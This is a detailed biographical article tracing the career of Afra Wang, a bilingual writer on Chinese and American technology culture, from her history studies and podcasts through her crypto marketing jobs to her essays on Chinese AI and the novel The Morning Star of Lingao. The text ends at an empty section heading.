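# Afra Wang: the career of a writer on Chinese technology culture

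## Education and first published writing, to 2018

Afra Wang is a bilingual writer who grew up in China, worked for several years in Silicon Valley and now writes in English about the technology culture of both places. She divides her time between London and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Big Think's *Afra Wang*, and publishes Concurrent, a Substack newsletter. Many English-language readers probably discovered her through a January 2026 essay in WIRED about *The Morning Star of Lingao*, a crowdsourced Chinese novel in which time travellers start an industrial revolution under the Ming dynasty. Kuo (2026), in *Afra Wang on "The Morning Star of Lingao"*, interviewed her about it for Sinica, his weekly podcast on Chinese affairs. Chinese-speaking listeners may know her better as a host of CyberPink (疲惫娇娃), a podcast on culture. Roots of Progress Institute's *Afra Wang*, a profile from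 a US nonprofit that gives fellowships to writers on technological progress, presents her as someone who understands that progress from both sides of the Pacific. She trained in history, and her first articles were about students, elections and Hong Kong.

### The name at the airport

In *On Typing Chinese*, an essay of 3 February 2025 for the online publication Reboot, Wang recalls an airline employee trying to print her boarding pass at Beijing Capital International Airport in the summer of 2003. The employee could not enter her given name, 曌 (Zhao), because it was not in the database, and apologised that the boarding pass would have to wait. The rare character combines those for sun, moon and sky, and Chinese readers associate it with Wu Zetian, the Tang dynasty empress who took it as her name.

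The computer failed because of how people typed Chinese at the time. They used an ordinary Latin keyboard and a program that converted their typing into characters. The airport used Smart ABC, which the Peking University professor Zhu Shoutao had invented in 1993 and Microsoft later built into Windows. The typist entered a sound in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin sounds in Latin letters, then pressed a number to pick from a list of characters with that sound. Since dozens of characters can share a sound, Smart ABC guessed from context which one the typist wanted. Typing *wo* brought up 我 ("I"), and adding an *m* brought up 我们 ("we"). This worked for common words but not for unusual names. When the employee typed *zhao*, the program offered 找 ("to search") and 照 ("to shine"), but not 曌.

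Wang told the story again in May 2026 in *Dancing in China's Digital Space*, a Made in China Journal podcast episode about the Chinese internet. In this version, the employee scrolls to the last page of the list in Smart ABC, the typing program, and still cannot find the character. Wang is not quite consistent about when she became obsessed with personal computers. She first says it happened at the airport, but a few sentences later she describes herself as already obsessed, constantly on internet forums and the Chinese messaging service QQ, before she found that such a powerful machine could not write her name.

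The second account fits the essay better. In the essay, she dates the first PC in her home to 2001 and remembers weekly computer classes in primary school where the only games pupils could play were typing games (in one, they chased criminals by spelling words correctly). So the airport episode was probably her first disappointment with a machine she already loved. Both accounts are her own, and both come more than twenty years after the event. By the time she wrote the essay, she was working in the cryptocurrency industry, according to Reboot's author note. The story is good evidence of how she now explains her interest in technology, but weaker evidence of what she wanted to write about when she was young.

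In the essay, Wang uses the incident to make a general point about design. She borrows the term "hypography" from the historian Tom Mullaney, whose book *The Chinese Computer* uses it to describe typing in Chinese as writing through an intermediate system of encoding and decoding. Unlike an English typist, who presses a key and sees that letter, a Chinese typist has to learn the intermediate system, and not everyone had the chance. The older method, Wubi, which the programmer Wang Yongmin invented in 1983, builds characters from five kinds of stroke, so users must know how to write a character by hand. At its peak, by Afra Wang's account, more than 90% of computer users in China typed with Wubi. It declined as pinyin programs got better at prediction and young people wrote less by hand.

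Older people who had never learned pinyin could not use the newer system. Some write on the screen with a finger, and others send voice messages. Wang writes that during the 2022 Shanghai lockdown, elderly residents had trouble ordering groceries and booking doctors on their phones. She concludes that designers build their own language and schooling into products they consider intuitive, and that people who share that background do not notice.

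### High school in China, college in California

Wang told Kuo that she completed her schooling in China and did not go to the United States until college. In high school she used VPNs to get around China's internet controls and read about American college applications, the Arab Spring, and parts of modern Chinese history that were new to her. American universities required her to take the Test of English as a Foreign Language, which included two timed essays that candidates had to type. She found that she struggled to type in English, though she was quick in Chinese.

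Wang arrived in California in 2012. In *On Typing Chinese*, she recalls watching American classmates type long notes while she kept stopping at unfamiliar words and concepts. For the first time, she was the one who couldn't keep up with the technology, and she compares this to the experience of older people in China who struggle with their phones. Much of the essay builds on this comparison, which comes more from her student years than from the airport.

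As she was finishing college, Wang contributed to *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, a discussion published by ChinaFile on 3 June 2016 that asked Chinese graduates of American universities whether they would return to China. The historian Yidi Wu, then about a year from her doctorate, opened it by saying that she would look for work anywhere but mainland China because she feared for academic freedom there. Another contributor, Gelebasang, had decided to go home, partly because he found China's uncertainty attractive. Wang did not choose a country. She wrote that four years at a very diverse college in California, where she had joined student organisations, had made her a "global citizen". She wanted her future to be in an open society, whether in China or the United States, where people accept difference and can criticise authority.

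In the same June 2016 comment, Wang wrote that her senior thesis was about the history of Taiwan and about Tsai Ing-wen, and that she had presented it at a history conference. Tsai had won Taiwan's presidential election that January and taken office in May. Wang does not name her college in the comment, and her later bios from ChinaFile, Columbia University and the Women's Media Center begin with her graduate studies.

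### Internships and a master's in history

By 20 April 2017, when ChinaFile updated its short bio of her, Wang was studying for a master's in international history at Columbia University in New York. She had already interned at *The Journal of Asian Studies* and at ChinaFile.

A later bio lists an internship at the Asia Society in New York and doesn't mention ChinaFile. The two bios seem to describe the same internship, since the Asia Society publishes ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, from an address on Park Avenue, according to ChinaFile's *Contact* (2017). But neither bio dates the internships, so they may have been separate.

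Wang took her master's in international and world history at Columbia and the London School of Economics. Columbia University's *Afra Wang*, a profile written after she finished the degree, lists both universities. It also mentions Loud Murmurs, the podcast she co-founded in March 2018, so it dates from that month or later.

At Columbia, she researched the negotiations between Britain and China from 1982 to 1984 over the future of Hong Kong, then a British colony. The talks ended in the Joint Declaration of 1984, in which Britain agreed to hand the territory to China in 1997. Her completed dissertation had a broader scope. The Women's Media Center, a US nonprofit that keeps a directory of women experts for journalists, describes it as a study of China's relations with the United States and Britain, and of soft power (influence through attraction instead of force), in the negotiation over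 Hong Kong's sovereignty.

This followed fairly naturally from her thesis on Taiwan, since both concerned a Chinese-speaking society outside Beijing's direct rule and the politics of its relationship with the mainland. Her other projects in 2017 were more scattered. According to her ChinaFile bio, they covered the one-child policy, the Walt Disney Company and China's "nuclear normalization" in the 1950s. The Disney project has something in common with the podcast on American popular culture that she helped start a year later.

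### First bylines

Wang began writing journalism for Chinese-language outlets while she was a student. The earliest articles listed in her Women's Media Center bio are two for the Chinese website of *The New York Times*. The first was published on 24 November 2016, about two weeks after Donald Trump's election, under a title that translates roughly as "Chinese students abroad after Trump's election: outsiders and insiders". The second, whose title means something like "A first-time marcher's anti-Trump march", followed on 26 January 2017, six days after the inauguration.

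Both titles suggest that she wrote as a Chinese student living through an American political upheaval and explaining it to readers of Chinese. In her later English-language work, she mostly explains China to the West. She told Kuo in 2026 that she still brings Western popular culture to Chinese listeners through her podcast.

She also wrote for Initium Media (端傳媒), a Chinese-language news outlet, and for *Iris*, an online magazine by Chinese film critics. ChinaFile's April 2017 bio lists Initium but not *Iris*, which appears only in bios from 2018 or later, so her film writing may have started after she had written on politics. The bios do not give the titles of her pieces for either outlet.

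In English, she took part in a second ChinaFile discussion, *Ivanka*, published on 14 April 2017, about Ivanka Trump's popularity in China. A video of Ivanka Trump's daughter Arabella singing a New Year song in Mandarin had spread widely there that February, and the editors wanted to know why some Chinese internet users admired Ivanka Trump both as a self-made woman and as the heir to a powerful family. One explanation from the contributors was that elites in the two countries had come to resemble each other in their nepotism. Another was that friendly gossip about the Trumps drew attention away from harder disputes between the governments. A third was that educated Chinese women, under pressure at work and from the marriage market, saw in her a woman who seemed not to have to choose between career and family. The topic suited the interests ChinaFile listed for Wang, then a student: nationalism,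 US–China relations, popular culture and Hong Kong politics.

### The 2017 award

According to Wang's bio at the Women's Media Center, the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA), a Hong Kong nonprofit, awarded her "Editorial Excellence" in 2017. The bio describes this as the most prestigious journalism award in Asia. IBTimes India (2017) also reported that people in Asia-Pacific publishing widely regard SOPA's prizes as the region's most prestigious.

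"Editorial Excellence" is the title of the whole competition, so the wording in Wang's bio does not show the category, the article, or whether she won alone or as part of a team. The Society of Publishers in Asia (2017) presented 95 awards under that title at a dinner in Hong Kong on 15 June 2017. IBTimes India counted 17 categories and more than 750 entries in English and Chinese, so roughly one entry in eight won an award. A panel of more than 100 journalists, editors and academics judged the entries.

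*The SOPA 2025 Awards for Editorial Excellence* (Society of Publishers in Asia, 2025) lists each prize with a publication and the title of an entry, and has two grades, an award for excellence and an honourable mention. If SOPA did the same in 2017, Wang's prize was for a particular piece at a particular outlet, which makes the missing title more noticeable.

Initium is a reasonable guess for the outlet, since Wang was writing for it by April 2017 and it won that year. The University of Hong Kong's journalism school reported that Zou Sicong had won in the explanatory reporting category with an Initium piece about the Cultural Revolution (JMSC, 2017). But the school was celebrating its own students and graduates, so Wang's absence from the report means little. Her having written for the same outlet as Zou also means little. Her bio is the only evidence for the award, and the winning piece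 remains unidentified.

### A writer without technology as a subject

The Women's Media Center's bio of Wang, from about 2018, lists her subjects as nationalism, gender, Chinese millennials, US politics, and social change in China and the United States. Columbia's list is the same. Neither list includes technology, and ChinaFile's 2017 bio doesn't include it among her interests. The closest mention is in the Women's Media Center's bio, which says she knew the history of popular culture and social media well, in describing what she brought to a podcast about films and television.

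Wang spent her free hours as a child on internet forums and eventually wrote about the internet, but in her early twenties she was writing about Trump, Hong Kong and Chinese students abroad, and preparing for what might have become an academic career. That interval affects how much weight to put on the airport story. ChinaFile described her in April 2017 as an "aspiring writer and scholar". In bios from 2018 or later she is a "writer, researcher, and podcaster", and the podcast was Loud Murmurs.

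## Chinese-language podcasts and technology jobs from 2018

Wang and three friends, all Chinese women living in New York, launched the podcast Loud Murmurs on International Women's Day, 8 March 2018. About a year later, judging by dates she has since given, she started working on a news app in Silicon Valley. She continued podcasting while working in technology until 2024, and for most of that time the two had little to do with each other.

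### Loud Murmurs

In *Loud Murmurs*, an essay for the website NüVoices, Wang (2018) explained where the podcast came from. Before she went to the United States, she learned about the country from its popular culture. At high school in China, she learned the basics of two-party politics from the comedian Jon Stewart, and about racial and religious tension from *South Park*. She didn't question what she watched. She was in awe of the sexual freedom in *American Pie*, for instance, and didn't notice how the film objectified women.

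The #MeToo movement against sexual harassment led the four friends to reconsider the American entertainment industry. They came to think that it helped to devalue and suppress women's voices around the world, while Chinese audiences were seeing more and more of its films. Wang quotes a former head of Hollywood's trade association, who said that China was building about 25 cinema screens a day. The friends chose the name because they wanted to amplify voices that others dismissed as murmurs.

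The hosts of Loud Murmurs spoke Mandarin, and Wang described the podcast as a way to "digest" what young people with two cultures watched every day. In their summary of the podcast, the hosts say that race, gender and politics are too often the subtext of popular culture and that they want to make them explicit. In the first season, they asked how much Wes Anderson, the director of *Isle of Dogs*, really loves Japan, and discussed Afrofuturism in *Black Panther* and what the film meant in China. They also devoted three episodes to *Westworld*, a television series about robots in a theme park.

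The podcast was weekly at first but came out every two weeks by its third season. By then its guests had included science fiction writers, comedians, scholars and journalists.

### CyberPink and Baihua

Wang's second podcast, CyberPink, has published episodes since 2 March 2022, according to the podcast directory Pod Engine. Its Chinese name, 疲惫娇娃, means something like "weary angels" and looks like a pun on 霹雳娇娃, the Chinese title of *Charlie's Angels*. Neither podcast's description mentions the other, so it is unclear whether one replaced the other. Of the two, only CyberPink appears in Wang's bios from 2024 onwards.

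CyberPink has a wider range than Loud Murmurs. Its hosts call it a "pan-culture" podcast that goes from the screen to the depths of the universe. They place themselves where China and the United States meet, in an age they see as turning inward, and say they want to observe and resist the ways politics and society shape popular culture. In March 2025 they discussed a Taiwanese drama about actresses and an American film about two cousins touring Holocaust sites in Poland. That November they discussed KATSEYE, a girl group formed by a South Korean company and an American label, and asked whether K-pop was exporting culture or a system of control. A trilogy on what they call the "vibe shift" in popular culture included an episode on the return of conservative femininity in America and ended in February 2026 with one on scarcity, by which they meant a loss of faith in the future as well as a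 shortage of money.

Other episodes are much sillier. In October 2025, as AI-generated "slop" was filling the internet, the hosts offered an hour of organic, human-made slop and hoped that listeners would learn nothing.

Kuo asked Wang in January 2026 whether she also explained Silicon Valley to Chinese readers. Wang pointed to the podcast, which does this for popular culture but not for technology. She called all the hosts "cultural in-betweeners", citing their conversation about *Hamnet*, Chloé Zhao's film of Maggie O'Farrell's novel about Shakespeare's family. Wang considered it a quintessentially English movie, but the hosts discussed it, including the catharsis they felt at the end, entirely in Chinese.

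The episode, published on 4 January, was more argumentative than her summary suggests. The hosts asked whether this was one more story of a literary giant draining the life out of the women around him, and whether linking women with herbs and prophecy empowers them or sets an old trap. Similar questions had come up on Loud Murmurs in 2018.

The podcast has become a small business. By 19 February 2026 it had reached episode 77, an average of about one episode every nineteen days. Listeners can support it through Patreon or, in China, through a local equivalent called Afdian. Sponsors have included the makers of a coffee machine and a neck massager. Wang has also gone to film festivals in Tokyo and Cannes through CyberPink, according to Roots of Progress Institute.

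CyberPink belongs to Baihua (百花, "a hundred flowers"), a community of Chinese-language podcasts that also includes Mei Lun Mei Huan (美轮美换). In the notes to episode 77, the hosts announced a Baihua newsletter on Substack. They said that listeners to either podcast, and anyone who had come to their book clubs and events, were already part of Baihua, which now wanted to build itself up more systematically. The CyberPink hosts and other members take turns writing the bilingual newsletter. They plan to document Chinese-language podcasting and public debate on the Chinese internet, and to show how Chinese creators who grew up online work across "parallel internets". Readers who could not open the Substack link could leave their email addresses on a Chinese survey site. Wang was still a co-host of CyberPink in May 2026, according to her bio at Made in China Journal.

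### News apps

Wang described her early technology career in The Blockchain Socialist's *China is a Process*, a podcast interview that Josh Davila recorded with her in Istanbul in November 2023. She said she had worked for about three years as an in-house journalist and "content product person" for two mobile news apps that used AI to recommend stories, then moved into crypto about a year and a half before the interview. That puts her work on the apps at roughly 2019 to spring 2022. She named neither the apps nor the company behind them, and it's unclear whether she had one employer or two.

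On Sinica, Wang described herself as a content manager and a growth manager in her first job, presumably the same work or the start of it. In a technology company, growth means winning and keeping users. Wang recalled that hundreds of people could work hard on a product to raise user retention (the share of users who keep coming back) by 2%, or the number of daily users by 1%. She studied the users and helped adjust the algorithm that selected stories for each of them. When she and her colleagues published certain content or slightly changed the algorithm, revenue rose the same day. Spending more on Facebook advertisements brought in more new users just as reliably.

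This seems to have left her with some sympathy for people who think in metrics. She told Kuo that she understood the "eagerness or straightforwardness" of the technology business because she had been part of it. But she doubted that she was fluent in its language of targets and optimisation, and said she was not a technologist.

Kuo's introduction credits her with "running newsrooms" in Silicon Valley. This most likely refers to the news apps, since no other job she has described involved a newsroom. She described her own role there in weaker terms than "running."

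### Mask Network and a day in Istanbul

In 2022 Wang joined Mask Network. According to BeInCrypto, its software lets people make cryptocurrency payments and use blockchain applications within ordinary social media sites. (A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly.) She stayed for two years as growth marketing manager, according to a work-history page signed "Afra". Her main subjects were decentralised social networks, which no single company owns, and digital identities that users control.

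She told Davila that people in crypto saw her as a bridge between those working in China or elsewhere in Asia and those working in the West. Chinese companies needed such a bridge because the Chinese government had banned sales of new digital coins in 2017 and cryptocurrency mining in 2021, which turned going overseas from a good strategy into a necessity. Wang had met a developer who was building something similar to ENS, a service that gives readable names to addresses on the Ethereum blockchain. He reckoned that his team could write all the ENS code in two weeks, and he couldn't understand why his project attracted so little interest. She answered that Chinese teams did not know how to present themselves in the language, culture and ideology of Ethereum's mostly Western mainstream.

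Her most visible project was Decentralized Social Day, held on 7 November 2023 at ZuConnect, a two-week gathering in Istanbul. According to ZuSocial's *Hacker House*, ZuConnect followed Zuzalu, a "pop-up city" started by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin. At Zuzalu, about 200 invited people lived together for two months at a resort in Montenegro. Wang attended and called it "life-changing", but she disliked the week on "network states" (online communities that hope to acquire land and political recognition). By her estimate, 99% of that week's organisers or speakers were men, or white men.

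Matters Lab's *ZuSocial Hacker House in Istanbul* (2023) reports that the Istanbul event had nine panels, more than 30 panellists and over 200 participants, and closed with a conversation between Buterin and Juan Benet, another well-known developer of decentralised technology. Davila moderated a panel on when to unplug and refused to start until everyone had switched off their phones. Participants told Wang afterwards that this was the most memorable moment of the day. In her introduction to the panel, she had written that people used to go online to escape reality but now put their phones down to escape.

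Her co-host that day was Guo Liu, a co-founder of Matters Lab, which runs a Chinese-language writing platform designed to resist censorship. Writers in mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong can exchange ideas there, which had become rare. Wang told Davila that the platform "really speaks to my desire of getting involved in crypto". Her choice is revealing for someone who worked in marketing, because the platform is essentially a publishing project and, as she pointed out, doesn't store its articles on a blockchain.

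### NEBRA Labs

From March to August 2024 Wang worked at NEBRA Labs as its first marketing and growth hire. Her work history gives the title as "Chief Growth Officer", in quotation marks. NEBRA worked on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets one party prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. A bank, for example, could confirm that an applicant qualifies for a loan without seeing the applicant's full financial history. Checking these proofs on a blockchain is expensive, so NEBRA combined many into one and checked that instead. In Coincub's *NEBRA’s Revolutionary Approach to Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Wang compared this to passengers sharing a car to the airport instead of each taking a taxi.

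She ran a ten-week launch campaign called "Proof Summer", helped to build a ticketing product and co-launched another podcast, xyz pod. She also organised developer events from start to finish. In her work history, she lists developer conferences and hackathons as one of the two main parts of her crypto career. This work is very probably what Kuo meant by "building developer communities".

### Five years or six

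The Roots of Progress Institute says Wang spent five years in Silicon Valley "across AI, media, and crypto". Kuo says she spent six years there. Big Think describes "many years" in AI and media but does not mention crypto.

Wang's own figures add up to a number in between, five and a half years (three at the news apps and two and a half in crypto), which could be rounded either way. Kuo may also have counted up to 2025, when Wang became a full-time writer. An author's note from February of that year still described her as working in the cryptocurrency industry, six months after she left NEBRA. She also did not spend all of this time in Silicon Valley, since she told Davila that she was in China when the government banned crypto mining in 2021.

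Kuo's phrase "covering AI and crypto" could suggest that Wang was a reporter on those subjects, which matters more than the difference of a year. For most of the period she worked inside the companies, on content and marketing, and she wrote about the industry as a journalist later.

### Technology becomes a subject

In the Istanbul interview, Wang said she had joined crypto for the "lofty pie in the sky idea" that it could give people more agency and help information flow better. She described this as a mantra that people in the industry had to repeat to themselves every morning. She linked the idea to her upbringing, when China's internet was fairly open and she could read Wikipedia and *The Economist*. She thought the engineers at Mask Network who wanted alternatives to Facebook and Twitter had benefited from the same openness, and that her generation might be the last "free" one in China.

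A year later she turned this into *Secondhand Liberalism* (Wang, 2024), a nine-minute talk at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers. According to the summary, people who grow up outside the West often get their liberalism "secondhand", from Western cultural products and from software and the internet, and she asked what happens if that stops. The talk combined her two lines of work. The idea that people absorb liberalism from Western culture was already in her 2018 essay, in which a Chinese teenager learned about American politics from comedians. The idea that software can carry political values, as films do, came from the world where she had spent the previous few years.

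An hour after her talk began, she joined Buterin and the writer Bruno Maçães on a panel about liberalism beyond the West. The conference's bio, in Devcon's *Afra Zhao Wang*, introduces her as a writer and researcher with a background in crypto growth, marketing and journalism. (It also says that she studied media as well as history, while Columbia University mentions only history.)

Crypto also gave Wang material for her writing. Chinese "cypherpunks", enthusiasts for privacy through cryptography, told her about *The Morning Star of Lingao*, the novel at the centre of her later WIRED essay. They recommended it as the greatest experiment in running an organisation without a boss. By spring 2025 she was interviewing crypto executives instead of working for them. CoinDesk's *Afra Wang* lists five such interviews for a conference in Toronto that May and calls her a freelance writer and journalist.

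## The move to full-time writing in 2025

Wang left her last technology job in August 2024, and in 2025 she became a full-time independent writer, according to Kuo. She had probably made the change by May, when CoinDesk called her a freelancer. Her bios don't explain the decision. When Kuo listed her old jobs on Sinica, she said it was almost like reliving her "past life".

She now wrote mainly in English, about AI and China, but much of her material came from conversations in Mandarin.

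### Concurrent

Wang uses her newsletter, Concurrent, to explore the "parallel and colliding tech and cultural currents" that shape Silicon Valley, China and other places, according to her Big Think bio. The newsletter's entry in the Reletter directory has nearly the same words. The name seems to play on "currents" and on the idea of two things happening at once.

The newsletter's start date is harder to establish. Wang's newsletter had its present name by about July 2025, when ChinaTalk, another newsletter, introduced her as the author, and none of her bios mentions an earlier name. Reletter counted 21 issues in early March 2026, and Wang's Substack archive shows that only six of them came out after September 2025. If the count is right, she had published fifteen by the end of that month. At her later pace, those fifteen would have taken more than a year, which would put the first issue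 in 2024, but she may have published more often at the beginning.

Wang published twelve posts on Concurrent between 10 October 2025 and 14 September 2026, about one a month, with none in December and none between mid-May and the start of September. Reletter wrongly describes the newsletter as weekly. It also lists only free issues, so Wang does not seem to have been charging for the newsletter in early 2026. CyberPink did have paying subscribers, who were useful to her English writing.

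### The Roots of Progress fellowship

The fellowship, whose full name is the Blog-Building Intensive, is a ten-week programme for people who want to write about progress, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Applications are now open for the 2025 Roots of Progress Blog-Building Intensive* (2025). Fellows discuss their ideas with each other, learn new ways of writing and get comments from professional editors, as the institute's *The Roots of Progress Fellowship* explains. They also work on building an audience, which must have been familiar to Wang, a former growth marketer.

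Wang was most likely in the third cohort of the Roots of Progress Institute's fellowship, in 2025, although her profile there gives no year. The programme only began in 2023, her profile lists her Silicon Valley jobs as past, and by January 2026 Kuo was describing Wang's fellowship as over. Other bios still called her a fellow, including one in China Books Review (2026) that February. The Roots of Progress Institute (2025) received more than 400 applications for the 2025 cohort. It had planned to take 25 people but took 31 of its 51 finalists. Wang recalled in 2026 that Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who has also written for the magazine Asterisk, was in the fellowship with her.

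Wang proposed a series of essays on the AI competition between China and the United States. Her profile describes China as both a challenge to Western technology communities and a mirror for them. According to the profile, as more countries develop advanced technology, people need ways of understanding progress that work across cultures and institutions. The profile does not identify the essays that came out of the fellowship, but several of her pieces from the second half of 2025 fit the proposal.

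### An interview from the year before

On 30 July 2025 Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, published *Decoding the Chinese Computer* (2025), Wang's interview with Tom Mullaney, the historian whose idea of "hypography" she had used in "On Typing Chinese". The interview appeared almost six months after that essay, but Wang writes in her introduction that they had spoken over Zoom "last year", so she interviewed him in 2024, before she finished the essay.

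The conversation covers some of the same topics, including the decline of Wubi, the typing method based on strokes. Mullaney also told Wang about Lois Lew, who demonstrated an electric Chinese typewriter to halls full of sceptical journalists and investors in the 1940s. Lew had to memorise its number codes for the demonstrations, but when Mullaney asked how she had done it, she couldn't explain.

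In the interview, Mullaney argued that a century and a half of adapting to Western machines had made Chinese speakers readier than English speakers to accept new ways of using computers. Wang's essay, however, was more concerned with older people in China whom each new system had left behind.

### From a Mandarin book club to an English essay

*Abundance*, by the American journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, came out in March 2025 and argues that the United States has made it too hard to build things. Wang listened to Klein's podcast and had long admired Thompson's essays. She and her friends organised two 90-minute discussions of the book in Mandarin for paying subscribers to CyberPink and to what she calls its sibling podcast, American Roulette (apparently the English name of Mei Lun Mei Huan). Most participants, like Wang, had grown up in China and studied in the West, and they included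 lawyers, academics, AI investors and engineers at large technology companies. The organisers jokingly called their group chat the "Ezra Thought Study Group", after the Communist Party's study groups on Xi Jinping Thought.

The discussions produced a transcript of about 100 pages. Wang had Anthropic's AI model Claude translate the text and make it readable for *Reading Abundance from China*, the version on Concurrent. She cut the parts that repeated the usual American debate about the book and warned readers that the speakers might have made factual mistakes. One speaker, for instance, said that American money had built Japan's bullet trains, which a footnote corrects to a World Bank loan. ChinaTalk, which covers China and technology, ran its own edition as highlights from a Mandarin discussion group. The audio version is dated 1 July 2025.

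Wang edited the discussion and took part in it, and she left in an argument that she did not clearly win. She maintained that the United States could not quickly rebuild its manufacturing because so much of it depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that workers learn through practice and cannot write down. She suggested that America might need Chinese workers to come and train its own to make iPhones. A machine learning engineer in New York told her that she was exaggerating. The engineer said that companies copy whole factories from one country to another all the time, and that globalisation would not have happened otherwise. Wang withdrew the phrase "secret sauce" but still held that China had needed decades, and a good deal of foreign help, to learn what it knows.

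She also raised the harm to workers that would come with copying Shenzhen, China's electronics manufacturing centre. After reading Leslie Chang's *Factory Girls*, a book about young migrant women on assembly lines in the early 2000s, she searched Chinese social media for recent posts by Foxconn workers. She was surprised by how little their lives seemed to have changed.

The essay's title is slightly misleading. All the speakers whose homes Wang mentions lived in New York, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, so they were reading *Abundance* "from China" only in the sense that they came from there. Wang had to travel to China to get a view from inside the country.

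Du Lei, a Bay Area technology investor who spoke at the book club, became one of her regular sources. After attending several AI events in Beijing, Wang published *Topology of "China AI"*, which begins with his observation that the Chinese and American AI industries have fundamentally different structures. She presented it as an attempt to help American and Chinese technologists understand each other, and acknowledged the limits of relying on a single voice. As she recalled in *China OS vs. America OS (2026 version)*, she published a conversation with Du and Hua Han, "China OS vs. America OS", in August 2025. *Topology* also led to an invitation from Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese affairs. In Sinocism's *Dispatches from China with Afra Wang and Jasmine Sun*, she and Sun, another newsletter writer, discussed their recent trip to China.

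### Four pieces in the autumn

Between 10 October and 19 November 2025 Wang published four long pieces on Concurrent, one of which also ran in a magazine.

"The Room Where AI Happens", the earliest of them, is about the Curve, a conference held at Lighthaven in Berkeley from 3 to 5 October. The organisers expected 250 people from AI companies, government, universities, investment firms and journalism, according to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025). Wang wrote about how people there thought about China, creativity, writing and when artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at most intellectual work) was likely to arrive. In *A Coalition For The Future*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht, another guest, picked out a moment when Wang sees Joe Biden's former AI adviser Ben Buchanan across a table and decides that this is "the room where it happens". Two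 years earlier, she had helped run a conference day in Istanbul.

Wang's "The China Tech Canon", which she posted on 22 October, appeared in Asterisk. It is a reply to the writer Tanner Greer, who in August 2024 described a "Silicon Valley canon" of books that shape the American technology elite. Wang asked what Chinese founders read and found that many devotedly study American business books, while some also use Mao Zedong's writings as a management manual. They adapt his strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside into a plan to win customers in smaller cities before the largest ones. She also included the Confucian classics, Jin Yong's martial-arts novels and Liu Cixin's science fiction, but doubted that founders of such different generations shared a single canon.

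For the essay, Wang used Chinese technology podcasts to find out what the younger AI founders read. She also drew on her memory of a Beijing subway line covered in advertisements for a biography of Elon Musk in the summer of 2016. Much of the evidence is what founders say in public about their reading, and Wang suspects some of them of wanting to be seen in the right company. For example, the Chinese edition of James Gleick's *The Information* has a series of forewords, several by well-known technology figures. The essay may therefore be a better guide to how founders want to look than to how they run their companies. In the last line, Wang suggests that Silicon Valley should start a book club. The essay received more likes than any other post on Concurrent over the next eleven months.

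*Story of A Beijing Vibe Coder*, from 7 November, is an interview with Liu Xiaopai, a programmer who had become known for using $50,000 worth of Claude in a month on a $200 subscription. ("Vibe coding" means describing a piece of software and letting an AI write it.) Wang thought the story of his usage captured something about the relentless work habits of Chinese engineers, and she talked to him about a month before publication. He spoke almost no English and had never studied or worked abroad, so her readers would rarely hear directly from someone like him.

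In her introduction, Wang writes that Liu makes about a million dollars a year from his software, almost all of it profit. In the interview, Liu gives that figure as revenue. He also says he earns more than 10 million yuan a year (about $1.4 million) from teaching courses, so he may have made more money from teaching his methods than from his software.

"Reading Breakneck from China", published on 19 November, drew on another book club discussion, which Wang and her podcast friends held in Chinese in late September. They discussed *Breakneck*, in which Dan Wang describes China as an "engineering state". He is a friend of hers, and in a note to the *Abundance* essay she had already credited his earlier writing with clarifying her ideas about industrialisation. The essay's subtitle describes a debate among "diaspora readers" about American decline, the collapse of civil society and the rule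 of law. "Diaspora readers" is a more accurate label than the title's "from China".

### A cultural in-betweener

Kuo remarked in their interview that Wang calls herself a cultural in-betweener, and asked whether moving between the two sides took conscious effort. Wang said it came naturally. She is a native speaker of Chinese but also feels native in English and in the way Silicon Valley talks. She wants to translate Chinese ways of thinking for Western readers with their context intact, in a humane and personal style, and gave "The China Tech Canon" as an example.

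She rarely translates technical material. She told Kuo that she is not a technologist and codes only now that AI has made it easier. Instead she relies on being "sensitive to vibes", such as the difference between how people think in Silicon Valley and in Hangzhou, Shenzhen or Beijing. She therefore depends on other people for claims about engineering or industry, and in 2025 she often let them make those claims in their own words, through interviews and edited transcripts.

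Kuo also asked whether Wang judged things differently depending on which culture she was in. She thought she did, and said that since childhood she had had a "double consciousness" in which two ideas could seem to contradict each other and both be true. Her taste was more stable. She told him that the films Zhang Yimou made in the 1990s are still good, even though Zhang later turned to propaganda spectacles for the state.

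## Magazine essays, a GovAI fellowship and her present role in 2026

On 20 January 2026, WIRED published Wang's essay on the novel *The Morning Star of Lingao*, titled "You've Never Heard of China's Greatest Sci-Fi Novel". Writing about the novel has probably brought her most of her English-language readers, and the essay led to several of her interviews that year. She told Kuo that the novel was "so poorly written" that she did not like reading it at all.

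### The WIRED essay

In the novel, 500 people from modern China land on Hainan during the Ming dynasty and build an industrial society from scratch. The writers began developing it together on an internet forum in about 2006. The cypherpunks who recommended it to Wang called it a "DAO", or decentralised autonomous organisation. Wang told Kuo that it had hundreds of thousands of contributors, but Ma Qianzu, one of the early writers, later told her there were hundreds, perhaps thousands. Its readers were engineers, developers and programmers, much like the people who had recommended it to her.

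Wang told Kuo that WIRED's headline is ironic because the novel is "honestly really bad". She values it as evidence of what people wanted while China was industrialising and urbanising. She suggested that the United States might need some poorly written collective science fiction of its own.

In *First, Dig the Latrines* (Wang, 2026), she summarised the essay's argument that the novel explains both China's modernisation and its current malaise, because it reveres industrial capacity "to the point of blindness". The novel's admirers call themselves the Industrial Party, though they are a loose network of engineers, science students, military enthusiasts and online political commentators rather than an actual party.

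Wang told Kuo that the book is far less popular than *Journey to the West*, and that its readers are a niche of mostly male technologists who see themselves as a pillar of China's development. She found the plot "semi-misogynist". She also thinks these readers' outlook has fallen out of favour. Perhaps ten years ago, people admired anyone who worked extremely hard for a promotion, but the mainstream mood now is to "lie flat" and do as little as the boss will tolerate.

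She reported that by March a class at Yale had assigned the essay and an unnamed European journal had commissioned a follow-up. Chinese readers had translated the essay and were passing it around behind China's internet controls. Kuo had invited her onto Sinica, and Kyle Chan, who also covers China, had invited her onto his own podcast. Chan (2026) spoke to her for 70 minutes in *Are There Tech Bros in China?*, an episode of 26 February, about the novel, "The China Tech Canon" and what she sees as four generations of Chinese technology founders.

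### Ma Qianzu gets in touch

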